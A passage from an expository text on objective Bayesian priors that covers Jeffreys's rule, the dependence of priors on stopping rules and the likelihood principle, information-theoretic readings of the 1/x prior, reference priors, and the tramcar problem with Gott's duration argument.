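The rule gives no answer for some scale parameters. Berger and colleagues consider a measurement that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ. Its density is 1/θ, and the curvature formula gives an information of −1/θ², which has no real square root. The squared slope gives +1/θ², but the usual theory doesn't apply to that number either, because it requires the slope to average to zero, and here the slope is −1/θ for every possible measurement. Both problems arise because the range of possible data depends on θ. Ratio invariance still gives 1/θ, as does the reference prior, which Berger and colleagues prefer.

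### Counting decays and waiting for them

Radioactive decay shows where the two approaches part. Let λ be the average number of decays per minute from a source, and suppose first that an observer counts for a fixed time T. Apart from terms without λ, the log-likelihood of n decays is n log λ − λT, and its slope is n/λ − T. The count has variance λT, so

I(λ) = λT/λ² = T/λ

and the general rule gives λ^(−1/2).

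Now suppose that the observer times the wait for the next decay instead. A wait of length t has density λe^(−λt), and the slope is 1/λ − t. The variance of the wait is 1/λ², so

I(λ) = 1/λ²

and the rule gives 1/λ. Waiting for r decays multiplies the information by r and leaves the prior unchanged.

Invariance under changes of time unit gives 1/λ, which agrees only with the second experiment. The argument from metres and centimetres works for the waiting times because changing the unit multiplies every recorded time by the same number. In the first experiment, the data are a count, which has no unit, and the unit of time enters through T, which is 1 for an observer who works in minutes and 60 for one who works in seconds. The two observers' information functions, T/λ and T′/λ′, contain different constants, so the general rule gives them proportional functions rather than identical ones. As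 we saw, a condition of proportionality allows any power of λ, including −1/2.

The fixed window sets a time scale because it separates rates the observer can measure well from those the observer can hardly measure. In a one-minute count, the error is about 1 per cent for a source with a rate of 10,000 per minute and about 10 per cent for a rate of 100. A source with a rate of 0.01 nearly always produces no decays, which shows that the rate is low but not whether it is 0.01 or 0.0001. An observer who instead waits for 100 decays gets an error of about 10 per cent whatever the rate, though the wait may be very long for a weak source.

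The prior λ^(−1/2) reflects how precisely the count determines the rate. It gives equal weight to equal steps in the square root of the expected count, so the ranges 0 to 1, 1 to 4 and 4 to 9 have the same weight. Rates far below one per window all fall within the first step, while rates well above one span many steps.

Each prior also gives a proper posterior for every possible result of its own experiment. If a one-minute count finds no decays, the λ^(−1/2) prior gives a posterior with a mean of 0.5 per minute and 95 per cent of its probability below 1.92. The 1/λ prior gives a posterior with an infinite integral in this case, which Jeffreys overlooked, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*. This problem cannot arise in the experiment that suits the 1/λ prior, because waiting for a decay guarantees that at least one is observed.

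The same guide suggests how Jeffreys could still defend 1/λ for counts. The counts come from a process in which e^(−λt) is the fraction of atoms that survive for a time t, so λ is a scale parameter there. This means choosing a prior for the source and ignoring how the observer watches it, which is sensible but isn't the general rule.

### Two ways to toss a coin

A coin shows the same effect without any units. For n tosses, with n fixed in advance, the information is n/(θ(1 − θ)) and the rule gives

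θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

This prior puts about 41 per cent of its weight on chances below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 per cent for a flat prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) questions whether anyone without real prior knowledge believes that extreme values are so much more probable than middling ones, and concludes that statisticians use the prior for its mathematical properties, not because it expresses a belief.

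Suppose instead that the experimenter tosses until the r-th success. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, give a simple formula for such cases. The information from the whole experiment is the information from one observation multiplied by the expected number of observations. On average it takes r/θ tosses to get r successes, so

I(θ) = (r/θ) × 1/(θ(1 − θ)) = r/(θ²(1 − θ))

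and the rule gives

θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

A coin with a small chance of success now gets many tosses, so the experiment measures small chances with about the same percentage error however small they are. Near zero the prior behaves like 1/θ, as it did for the waiting times. Its total weight is infinite, even though θ lies between 0 and 1. Bernardo (1997), in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, suggests that one could restrict θ to values above some small positive limit, since this experiment assumes that successes are possible.

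Other stopping rules give stranger priors. If the experimenter stops after three successes in a row, the expected number of tosses is (1 + θ + θ²)/θ³. Sun and Berger's formula then gives a prior proportional to 1/θ² near θ = 0.

Suppose that the data are 3 successes and 9 failures. The posterior depends on why the tossing stopped.

| When the tossing stopped | Prior from the general rule | Posterior mean of θ |
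|---|---|---|
| After 12 tosses | θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) | 0.269 |
| At the third success | θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) | 0.240 |
| At the ninth failure | θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1) | 0.280 |

The differences are modest, so the objection to the rule is mainly one of principle. The posterior in the first row has a standard deviation of about 0.12, and switching to either of the other designs removes the equivalent of half a success or half a failure from it. The effect shrinks with more data. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) describes two physicists who each record 10 successes in 100 trials, but one fixed the number of trials in advance and the other fixed the number of successes. The general rule gives them posterior means of 0.104 and 0.100, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

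### The likelihood principle

The likelihood is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹ in all three rows of the table. The constant factor does not depend on θ, and it differs between rows because the designs allow different numbers of orderings. The likelihood principle holds that all the information an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood of the observed data, and that proportional likelihoods provide the same information. If that is right, the three experimenters have learned the same thing about the coin.

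Berger calls the principle the greatest counterexample in statistics because it conflicts with most standard methods, even though Allan Birnbaum derived it in 1962 from two premises that many statisticians accepted. One premise concerns sufficiency: if a summary of the data retains everything relevant to θ, two data sets with the same summary should lead to the same conclusion. The other concerns conditioning. Suppose a laboratory gives an employee one of two instruments at random, a new one with an error variance of 1 or an old one with a variance of 3. The employee should report the variance of the instrument in hand, not the average of 2.

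Ordinary significance tests violate the principle. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the example of 3 successes in 12 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of at least 9 failures is 0.073 when the number of tosses is fixed at 12 and 0.033 when tossing stops at the third success. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the same tosses are significant evidence of bias under the second plan but not the first.

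Bayesians often cite this as a fault that their method avoids. If the prior is fixed in advance, the posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) explains that an experimenter may stop because of the results so far or because the money has run out, and the stopping rule then contributes a factor that does not depend on θ. But when the decision to stop carries evidence about θ beyond the recorded data, *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) notes that the likelihood should include that evidence.

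Under the general rule, the prior depends on the experiment's design, because I(θ) is an average over all the data that the design could have produced, including data that did not occur. Lindley criticised this in his *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*. Jeffreys had attacked significance tests for relying on results that had not happened, and Lindley found it surprising that he then averaged over such results himself. Jeffreys regarded the chance θ as a real property of the thing under study, so ignorance of it should not depend on how someone plans to study it. In their *Rejoinder*, Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) accepted the criticism and admitted that they had missed this point in their guide to Jeffreys's book.

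Lindley's objection seems right if the prior is supposed to describe ignorance about the coin. A person who plans 12 tosses and then decides to stop at the third success instead has learned nothing about the coin, but the general rule changes their prior.

### How defenders reply

Bernardo treats the posterior from the Jeffreys prior as what someone could conclude if the data dominated their prior knowledge. Like most defenders of the prior, he does not claim that it describes anyone's ignorance. How far the data can dominate depends on the experiment, so a different experiment calls for a different prior. Investigators with prior opinions can compare their own posterior with this one to see how much those opinions affect the conclusions. The reply is consistent, but it gives up Jeffreys's original aim of a single prior for a single state of knowledge.

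A second defence concerns how often the conclusions are right. Suppose an investigator repeats an experiment many times and each time reports an upper limit with a posterior probability of 95 per cent. We would like about 95 per cent of these limits to lie above the true value. Berger and colleagues cite a 1963 theorem by Welch and Peers which shows that, for one unknown and a smooth likelihood, √I is the only prior for which the error in this percentage shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With other reasonable priors, the error shrinks only like 1/√n.

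For example, if t is the total waiting time until the third decay and the prior is 1/λ, the product λt has the same distribution whether we treat λ or t as uncertain. The 95 per cent upper limit on λ is then 6.30/t, which exceeds the true rate in exactly 95 per cent of repetitions. The rule's prior for counts, λ^(−1/2), raises the limit to 7.03/t, which exceeds the true rate in 97.1 per cent of repetitions. Repeating the experiment means repeating its design, so a prior must take the design into account to get these frequencies right. Anyone who wants accurate frequencies for every design must therefore give up the likelihood principle, and the disagreement is over which of the two matters more.

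Some defenders also doubt the likelihood principle itself. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (Lewis, 2013) cites work by Michael Evans and Deborah Mayo that disputes Birnbaum's derivation of the principle. Berger still presented the derivation as a proof in 2025. Even if the derivation fails, Lindley's complaint stands, because it rests on what ignorance of a chance should mean.

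Lewis addresses a more practical difficulty, which Kass and Wasserman had also raised. Suppose one experiment counts 3 decays in a minute, and a second experiment on the same source runs until the third decay, which comes after exactly a minute. If we apply the general rule to the first experiment and then update on the second, the posterior mean is 3.25 per minute. In the opposite order, it is 3. The order in which we analyse two fixed sets of results should not change the posterior.

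Lewis's remedy is to treat the two experiments as one and add their information before taking the square root. For a count over a time T and a wait for r decays, this gives

√(T/λ + r/λ²) = √(λT + r)/λ

This prior behaves like 1/λ when the rate λ is far below r/T and like λ^(−1/2) when it is far above, so its shape now depends on the time scale of the fixed window. In the example, the posterior mean is about 3.12, whichever experiment comes first.

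The drawback is that the posterior from one experiment can no longer serve as the prior for the next, as it did for the two dice. The investigator has to keep the likelihood and the Fisher information separately. After each new experiment, the investigator multiplies the likelihoods, adds the Fisher information, and recomputes the posterior. A scientist who has only the published posterior from an earlier experiment cannot do this without also knowing how that experiment was designed.

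## In what senses a logarithmic scale for information follows

The claim that information about a positive quantity is logarithmic can mean several things, and they don't all rest on the same assumptions. The 1/x prior is flat in the logarithm of x, and information measured in bits is also a logarithm, so the two are easy to conflate.

### Surprisal in cells of fixed width

Suppose that x lies between 1 and 1000, that its prior is 1/x, and that a display shows it to two decimal places. Each possible reading is then a cell of width 0.01. The total weight of the prior is ln 1000, or 6.91, so the cell at x has a probability of about 0.01/(6.91x). Its surprisal is

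log₂ x + log₂(6.91/0.01) = log₂ x + 9.43 bits

| Reading near | Surprisal with the 1/x prior | Surprisal with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 10 | 12.8 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 100 | 16.1 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 1000 | 19.4 bits | 16.6 bits |

With the 1/x prior, doubling x adds one bit of surprisal. Multiplying x by ten adds 3.32 bits, the surprisal of one decimal digit when all ten digits are equally likely. A reading of 731.42 has two more digits than a reading of 7.31, and about 6.64 more bits of surprisal.

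The constant 9.43 depends on the limits of x and the width of the cells. If x had no limits, the constant would be infinite, but the difference in surprisal between two cells would still be the logarithm of the ratio of their positions.

Surprisal also grows logarithmically under other priors. If the density is proportional to x^(−s), each doubling of x adds s bits. The prior λ^(−1/2), which Jeffreys's general rule gives for counts, adds half a bit per doubling. Logarithmic growth therefore does not by itself show that a prior is ratio-invariant. Among these priors, only 1/x adds exactly one bit per doubling.

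### Readings with a fixed percentage error

Many instruments have an error that is a fixed percentage of the reading. If the error is 1 per cent, the natural cells run from x to 1.01x. The 1/x prior gives each cell the weight ln 1.01, whatever x is, so every reading has the same surprisal.

Take a range from 0.001 to 1000. The number of cells is

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) = 13.816 / 0.00995 ≈ 1388

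and a reading carries log₂ 1388, or 10.4 bits. Extending the range adds surprisingly little.

| Range, in factors of ten | Cells of 1% | Information in a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 694 | 9.4 bits |
| 6 | 1388 | 10.4 bits |
| 12 | 2777 | 11.4 bits |
| 24 | 5554 | 12.4 bits |

Each doubling of the number of decades (factors of ten) doubles the number of cells, which adds one bit. The total information therefore grows with the logarithm of the log-range. Halving the error to 0.5 per cent also adds almost exactly one bit, about as much as extending the range from six decades to twelve.

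A grid of equal-width cells would need far more cells. To separate values 1 per cent apart near 0.001, each cell has to be 0.00001 wide, so the range from 0 to 1000 needs 100 million cells, and identifying one takes 26.6 bits. Most of those bits record distinctions that the instrument can't make, such as the difference between 999.99998 and 999.99999.

The claim that readings carry equal information at every magnitude assumes both a constant percentage error and a prior that gives equal weight to equal ratios. Suppose the error is 1 per cent throughout but the prior is flat from 0 to 1000. A reading near 1000 has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, one near 1 has about 16.6 bits, and one near 0.001 has about 26.6 bits, because the 1 per cent interval around a smaller value is narrower and a flat prior gives it less probability.

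### Distance measured in standard errors

Whether the percentage error really is constant depends on the experiment, and the Fisher information can tell us. Since one over its square root is roughly the typical error of an estimate, or standard error, we can measure how far apart two values are by counting the standard errors that fit between them:

distance = ∫ √I(θ) dθ from θ₁ to θ₂

Statisticians call this the Fisher–Rao distance. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, trace the idea to Hotelling in 1930 and Rao in 1945. They also cite a theorem showing that the distance comes from the only measure of local distance, up to a constant factor, that stays the same when we replace the data with a summary that keeps everything relevant to the unknown.

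For a scale parameter, the information is c/σ², and the integral of √c/σ is a logarithm. With n normal observations and a known mean, the information is 2n/σ², so

distance = √(2n) ln(σ₂/σ₁)

If n = 50 and σ₂ = 1000σ₁, then √(2n) = 10 and ln 1000 ≈ 6.91, so the two values are about 69 standard errors apart. Each factor of ten contributes about 23 standard errors, wherever it falls on the scale, so equal ratios are equally distinguishable. The same factor of 1000 spans about 49 standard errors for 50 exponential lifetimes and about 35 for 50 Cauchy measurements.

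In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) interpret such a length L as the approximate number of distinguishable points along the line. For an error of 1 per cent, the length is 13.816/0.01, or about 1382. This is close to the 1388 cells in the previous example, which come from dividing by ln 1.01, slightly less than 0.01.

Jeffreys's general rule gives equal prior weight to equal distances. The distance is logarithmic only if the typical error is proportional to the unknown quantity, which is true for a scale parameter but not for every positive quantity. For decays counted during one minute, with average count λ, the information is 1/λ and the distance is 2(√λ₂ − √λ₁). Averages of 1 and 10 are 4.3 standard errors apart, while averages of 10 and 100 are 13.7 apart. For the mean of normal data with a known standard deviation, the distance is the difference between the two values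 divided by the standard error.

The distance of 69 counts the small steps between the two values, not how strongly the data would favour one over the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures evidence more directly. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the true value to its probability under a rival value. Miyamoto and colleagues note that, with natural logarithms, the divergence between neighbouring values is half the square of the Fisher–Rao distance.

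For values far apart, the expected evidence from a measurement depends strongly on which value is true, although the Fisher–Rao distance is the same in both directions. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and the rival value is 1000. One normal measurement then gives on average 9.2 bits of evidence for the truth. If the true value is 1000 and the rival is 1, it gives about 720,000 bits, because a typical measurement would be hundreds of standard deviations from the mean if the rival were right. So "equal ratios are equally distinguishable" is true of steps along the scale, but a thousandfold underestimate is much easier to detect than a thousandfold overestimate.

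### Entropy for a continuous quantity

Entropy is average surprisal. For a finite list of possibilities it is −Σ p log p, and the analogous formula for a density is −∫ p log p dx. The value of this integral depends on the unit of x. A flat density between 1 and 2 metres has an entropy of 0 bits in metres, about 6.6 bits in centimetres and about −10 bits in kilometres.

Jaynes pointed out that Claude Shannon's derivation of entropy works only for discrete possibilities, and that nobody had derived the integral from anything. He started instead from a large number N of separate points packed along the line, with N m(x) dx of them in a short interval dx. Here m(x) describes how densely the points lie. Each point near x then has a probability of p(x)/(N m(x)), and the ordinary entropy of the whole set is

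log N − ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

The term log N grows without limit as the number of points increases, but it is the same for every p, so Jaynes dropped it and kept the integral with its minus sign. Re-expressing x changes p and m in the same way, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same.

Now let m(x) be 1/x. Write u for ln x and q(u) for the density of u. By the change-of-variables rule, q(u) = x p(x), which is exactly p/m, and therefore

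−∫ p(x) log(x p(x)) dx = −∫ q(u) log q(u) du

The entropy of x relative to the 1/x measure is the ordinary entropy of ln x. Changing the unit of x only adds a constant to ln x, so this entropy stays the same.

Between two known limits, the density with the largest entropy is always proportional to the m we put in. It is proportional to 1/x when m is, so this result doesn't independently support the 1/x prior. The range from 1 to 1000 illustrates this in bits.

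| How we divide the range | Entropy of the flat prior | Entropy of the 1/x prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of width 0.01 | 16.6 bits | 14.4 bits |
| Cells of 1% | 8.1 bits | 9.4 bits |

The flat prior is more uncertain than the 1/x prior about which equal-width cell holds x, but less uncertain about which equal-ratio cell does. Kass and Wasserman call the approach rather circular, because choosing m is almost as hard as choosing a prior. They add that −Σ p log p involves a similar hidden choice, because it counts every listed possibility equally.

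Jaynes would not have disputed this. He said that m is, apart from a constant factor, the prior for complete ignorance, and he wanted to derive it from transformation groups. We maximise entropy afterwards, once we know something more. For example, if we know the mean and variance of ln x, maximising entropy relative to 1/x gives the log-normal distribution, in which ln x is normally distributed.

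If we know only the average of x, the distribution with maximum entropy relative to a flat m on the positive numbers is the exponential. Relative to 1/x, there is no maximum, because spreading probability over ever smaller values raises the entropy of ln x without limit while hardly changing the average of x.

A method due to the econometrician Arnold Zellner shows what goes wrong without m. As Kass and Wasserman describe it, Zellner's prior maximises the average information in the data density, ∫ p log p, minus the information in the prior, measured by the same kind of integral. The solution is proportional to the exponential of ∫ p log p. For a scale parameter σ, this integral is −ln σ plus a constant, so the prior is 1/σ. This agrees with the Jeffreys prior, but only because we started from σ. If we apply the method to the variance v = σ² instead, the integral is −½ ln v plus a constant,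 and the prior on v is v^(−1/2), which is equivalent to a flat prior on σ.

### The prior that leaves the most to learn

The argument for √I that Ghosh reviewed, based on the expected distance between prior and posterior, goes back to a proposal by Lindley in 1956. He measured the information expected from an experiment by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over the data that might occur. For example, suppose we have a flat prior on a coin's chance of success θ and toss the coin once. A success changes the density from 1 to 2θ, and the average of log₂(2θ) under the new density is 0.28 bits. A failure gives the same amount by symmetry, so the expected information from the toss is 0.28 bits.

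In 1979 Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that maximizes this expected information when the experiment is repeated many times. The idea is that a prior that already contains a lot of information leaves less for the data to supply. As Berger and colleagues note, a prior with all its weight on one value leaves nothing to learn. They call Bernardo's choice the reference prior.

If we treat θ as a signal and the data as a noisy message about it, the expected information is, in telecommunications terms, the mutual information between them. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) describes its maximum as the capacity of the channel, so the reference prior corresponds to the distribution of signals that achieves this capacity.

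Why does this lead to √I? Kass and Wasserman give the answer through an approximation that they credit to Clarke and Barron, among others. For one unknown and n observations, with n large, the expected information is about

½ log(n/(2πe)) + ∫ f(θ) log(√I(θ)/f(θ)) dθ

where f is the prior and I is the Fisher information from one observation. The first term doesn't involve the prior. For the second, let Z be the area under √I, which we assume is finite, and let J = √I/Z be the prior from Jeffreys's rule. The second term is then

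log Z − ∫ f(θ) log(f(θ)/J(θ)) dθ

The remaining integral is the divergence of f from J, which is never negative and is zero only when f and J are the same. Jeffreys's rule therefore gives the maximum.

The maximum itself has a simple form. The total Fisher–Rao length for n observations is L = √n Z, and the expected information is

log₂(L/√(2πe)) = log₂(L/4.13) bits

A normal distribution has the same entropy as a uniform distribution 4.13 standard deviations wide, so if each step of the scale is one standard error wide, errors blur about four steps together.

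In the earlier example of 50 normal measurements with a known mean and a standard deviation σ between 1 and 1000, the length is 69. Dividing by 4.13 gives 16.7, and the expected information is about 4.1 bits. With a flat prior on σ it would be about 2.7 bits, because that prior puts 90 per cent of its weight on values between 100 and 1000 and so already assumes much of what could have been learned from the data.

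For n tosses of a coin, the length is π√n. The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times, which gives a length of 314 and about 6.2 bits of information about the coin's bias. Recording the tosses themselves would take about 10,000 bits if the coin were fair.

In both examples, quadrupling the data adds only one bit, because the length L grows with the square root of n. For a scale parameter, doubling the number of decades in the range also doubles L, and so adds one bit.

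Jeffreys's rule gives no answer for measurements that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ. In this case, the formula that Berger and colleagues use for the reference prior gives 1/θ for any number of repetitions, not just in the limit.

The weak point of the argument is its premise that we should want the data to supply as much information as possible. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) instead proposes maximising the average uncertainty about the unknown that remains after seeing the data. This equals the entropy of the prior minus the expected information from the data, so it favours a vague prior but penalises one that makes the data very informative. With plenty of data, Jeffreys's rule puts more weight where the Fisher information is high, whereas the alternative puts less there. Both are attempts to avoid claiming knowledge we don't have, which suggests that "least informative"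 is too vague to pick out one prior.

### With finite data, the best prior is a set of points

Bernardo's definition uses unlimited repetitions because the prior that maximises the expected information from only the experiment we plan to do is usually not a smooth density. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a single coin toss, where the best prior puts probability 1/2 on θ = 0 and 1/2 on θ = 1.

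| Prior for one toss | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0.28 bits |
| Jeffreys's rule | 0.44 bits |
| Half on θ = 0, half on θ = 1 | 1 bit |

A toss can provide at most one bit. The two-point prior achieves this maximum because each possible value of θ determines the result.

The optimal prior is concentrated on points because of a general balance condition. Each value of θ has an expected information gain, which is the information we would expect to gain if that value were true. If some value gave more than the average, we could raise the average by moving prior weight towards it. At the optimum, every value with any weight must therefore give the same amount, and no other value can give more. For one toss and the two-point prior, θ = 0 and θ = 1 each give one bit, and a fair coin gives none. Mattingly and colleagues explain that, with finite data, the expected gain varies so smoothly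 with θ that it can reach its maximum only at isolated points, unless it is constant everywhere.

The best prior has more points when there is more data. Mattingly and colleagues find that it has five when a position lies between two limits that are ten standard errors apart. Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, show that if this distance is L standard errors, the number of points grows like L^(4/3) while the information grows like log L, so the points eventually outnumber the values that the data can tell apart. Their spacing, measured in standard errors, shrinks like L^(−1/3), so halving it requires an eightfold increase in L, or 64 times as much data. In the limit, the points merge into the Jeffreys prior.

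The exception is an exact continuous symmetry. For a position on a circle, which has no ends, Mattingly and colleagues find that the best prior is constant. The positive numbers have a comparable symmetry under multiplication, and the 1/x prior is constant in log x. But log x has no limit in either direction, so the expected information has no finite maximum. Imposing limits makes the maximum finite but breaks the symmetry, so the best prior should be concentrated at discrete points, as it is for a position between two limits. For a bounded scale parameter, the 1/x prior therefore maximises the expected information only approximately, when data are plentiful.

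It's hard to regard a prior confined to a set of points as anyone's opinion. With the two-point prior, a single success makes us certain that the coin will always succeed. Berger and colleagues reject such priors as unappealing in practice, partly because they change with the sample size. Abbott and Machta concede that these priors would look extremely strange to someone who uses today's posterior as tomorrow's prior. They reply that Jeffreys's rule already breaks with that practice, since it requires a new prior for a new kind of experiment. They also regard a million repetitions of an experiment as a different experiment, equivalent to one with a much more precise instrument.

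That reply is a fair argument against defenders of Jeffreys's rule, but it moves further from the original question. The two-point prior works very well for showing which values this one toss could distinguish, but poorly for describing what someone who knows nothing about the coin should believe.

### Where Shannon's logarithm comes from

So far we have assumed that information is the logarithm of a probability. The reason for using a logarithm is that it makes information additive, and this does not depend on the 1/x prior. Ralph Hartley proposed in 1928 that choosing one of N equally likely symbols conveys log N units of information. There are N² possible two-symbol messages, and log N² is 2 log N, so a message twice as long carries twice the information. Shannon's 1948 measure extends this to unequal probabilities by averaging −log p. Kass and Wasserman note that three axioms are enough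 to justify it, and the crucial one concerns how uncertainty adds up when we split a choice into stages.

For a single event the argument is short. Let h(p) be the information we gain when an event of probability p happens. Two independent events with probabilities p and q both happen with probability pq. If their information is to add, then

h(pq) = h(p) + h(q)

The only continuous solutions are h(p) = −k log p, where the constant k fixes the unit. Rolling a 3 on the four-faced die has a surprisal of 2 bits, and rolling two in a row has a probability of 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits. If we measured information by 1 − p instead, one roll would give 0.75 and two would give 0.94, not 1.5. The outcomes in this example have no unit or size, and the calculation uses no prior over magnitudes.

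Jaynes drew attention to another way to derive the same formula, by counting. Suppose a quarter of the tosses in a long series are successes. The number of possible orderings grows roughly exponentially with the length of the series, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the length. For 100 tosses with 25 successes, the base-2 logarithm of the number of orderings is 0.777 per toss. For 1000 tosses with 250 successes it is 0.806, and as the series gets longer it approaches 0.811, the entropy of one toss in bits.

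This logarithm and the one in the 1/x prior both appear because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, but what is multiplied differs. In the equation from ratio invariance, f(λ) = q f(qλ), a change of unit multiplies a quantity by q. Additivity leads to h(pq) = h(p) + h(q), in which the probabilities of two independent events are multiplied to give the probability that both occur.

Both logarithms appear in the formula for the information in a reading with a 1 per cent error on a range from a to b:

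log₂( ln(b/a) / ln 1.01 )

The inner logarithms come from ratio invariance, which makes ln x the coordinate in which to count equal cells. The outer one comes from additivity, which makes the logarithm the measure of information. We can change either without the other. With a flat prior and cells of width δ, the formula becomes log₂((b − a)/δ), which has no logarithm of x but is still in bits. If we keep the 1/x prior and report the number of cells, equal ratios still count equally, but the counts for two independent readings multiply instead of adding. Two readings with 1388 possible results each have about 1.9 million together. In bits, each reading gives 10.44 and the total is 20.88.

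For the odds on a hypothesis, the two logarithms coincide, which may be one reason people confuse them. Haldane's prior is flat in the log-odds, and independent pieces of evidence also add on that scale, because each piece multiplies the odds. For a length or a decay rate, rescaling the quantity and combining evidence are different operations. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies every length by 100 but supplies no evidence about them.

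## The 1/n prior for whole numbers

The number of tramcars in a town has no unit, so the argument from the two watches doesn't apply to it directly. Jeffreys still used the 1/x prior for unknown whole numbers, writing it as 1/n. The results are sensible for large numbers, but for small ones they depend on details that ratio invariance doesn't determine. For whole numbers, we can also interpret the prior in terms of message length, which gives another explanation for its infinite total weight.

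### The tramcar problem

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman gave Jeffreys this problem. A traveller walks into a foreign town of unknown size, and the first tramcar in sight is numbered 100. If the town numbers its tramcars from 1 upwards, how many does it have?

If there are n tramcars and the traveller is equally likely to meet any of them first, the likelihood of meeting number 100 is 1/n when n is at least 100 and zero otherwise. The likelihood is highest at n = 100, but Robert and colleagues point out that this is a poor estimate. A tramcar's number can never exceed the total, so the estimate is nearly always too low.

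With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to 1/n for n ≥ 100. The sum of 1/n over all these values is infinite, so there is no posterior distribution. Jeffreys ruled out the flat prior for this problem and used 1/n instead. The posterior is then proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum, and

P(n > N | tramcar 100) ≈ 100/N

Adding up the terms exactly gives a median of 199, a 9.9 per cent probability that the town has more than 1000 tramcars, and a 5 per cent probability that it has more than 2000. The posterior has no finite mean, because multiplying 1/n² by n gives 1/n, whose sum is infinite.

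One could rescue the flat prior by imposing an upper limit on n, but the limit would then largely determine the answer.

| Upper limit on n | Median, flat prior | Median, 1/n prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1000 | 197 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 199 |
| None | no posterior | 199 |

In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys remarks that people who asked about the problem usually felt that there was something special about twice the number seen, but couldn't say what. This may be because a traveller who always guesses that n is at most twice the number seen would be right for about half of the tramcars in any town, those with numbers in the upper half of the range.

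Further sightings quickly narrow the estimate. After k independent sightings, the highest of which is m, the posterior is proportional to 1/n^(k+1), and the probability that n exceeds N is about (m/N)^k. If the traveller has seen three tramcars and the highest number is 100, the median falls to about 125 and the probability that n exceeds 1000 falls to about 0.1 per cent.

With two sightings, even the flat prior gives a posterior proportional to 1/n². Replacing the flat prior with 1/n therefore has the same effect as seeing one more tramcar whose number is no higher than the highest already seen. Jeffreys remarked that a change of prior matters about as much as one extra observation, and here the equivalence is exact.

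### Why the invariance is only approximate

Doubling every positive whole number gives only the even ones, and halving 3 gives 1.5. Since most changes of scale don't turn whole numbers into whole numbers, we can't require the prior to stay the same under all of them, but we can still check whether it gives the same weight to ranges with the same ratio. Under 1/n, the numbers from 1 to 9 have a total weight of 2.829, those from 10 to 99 have 2.348, and those from 100 to 999 have 2.307. The weights approach ln 10, or about 2.303, but the first range's weight is 23 per cent higher than that.

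Jeffreys gave the prior as 1/n plus possible terms of order 1/n², and saw no way to determine those terms. Other priors with the same leading term include 1/(n + 1) and ln(1 + 1/n), which is the weight that the continuous 1/x prior gives to the interval from n to n + 1.

| Prior | Weight of 1–9 | Weight of 10–99 | Weight of 100–999 | Chance of 2 or more tramcars after seeing number 1 | Chance of 200 or more after seeing number 100 |
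|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2.829 | 2.348 | 2.307 | 39% | 49.9% |
| ln(1 + 1/n) | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 45% | 49.9% |
| 1/(n + 1) | 1.929 | 2.258 | 2.298 | 50% | 50.0% |

The second prior gives the three ranges exactly equal weight, but only because we matched n with the interval from n to n + 1. Matching it with the interval from n − ½ to n + ½ would be just as natural, and would make the weights unequal again. The choice makes no practical difference for tramcar 100, but for tramcar 1 it moves the answer from 39 to 50 per cent, and ratio invariance doesn't determine which figure is right.

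### Gott's argument about how long things last

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied what turned out to be the same mathematics to time. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of its lifetime, when between 1/40 and 39/40 of that lifetime has passed. Its future should therefore last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a human species 200,000 years old, this gives a total lifetime of roughly 0.2 to 8 million years.

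Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, makes the connection with Jeffreys explicit. The total duration T takes the place of the number of tramcars, and the present age t takes the place of the number on the tramcar. The likelihood is 1/T for T ≥ t and the prior is 1/T, so the posterior is proportional to 1/T² and

P(T > N) = t/N

With N = 2t, the probability that the thing will last at least as long again is one half. The probability that its total lifetime will reach 40t, the upper end of Gott's range, is 2.5 per cent.

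Gott also treats the number of planets on which humans will ever be born as a tramcar problem. Since we were born on planet number 1, he puts the chance of at least one more at 50 per cent. The approximation is inaccurate here, as summing the terms exactly under the 1/n prior that Gott cites gives 39 per cent.

To test the rule for durations, Gott followed the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Of the 312 cases settled by 2003, 295 (94.6 per cent) fell within the 95 per cent limits.

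The physicist Carlton Caves objects that such tests don't show that the rule holds for one particular thing whose age we know. If we observe many things at a random moment, about 95 per cent will be in the middle 95 per cent of their lifetimes, however long those lifetimes tend to be. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, recalls collecting the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not reach twice its age. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. None of the six reached twice its age.

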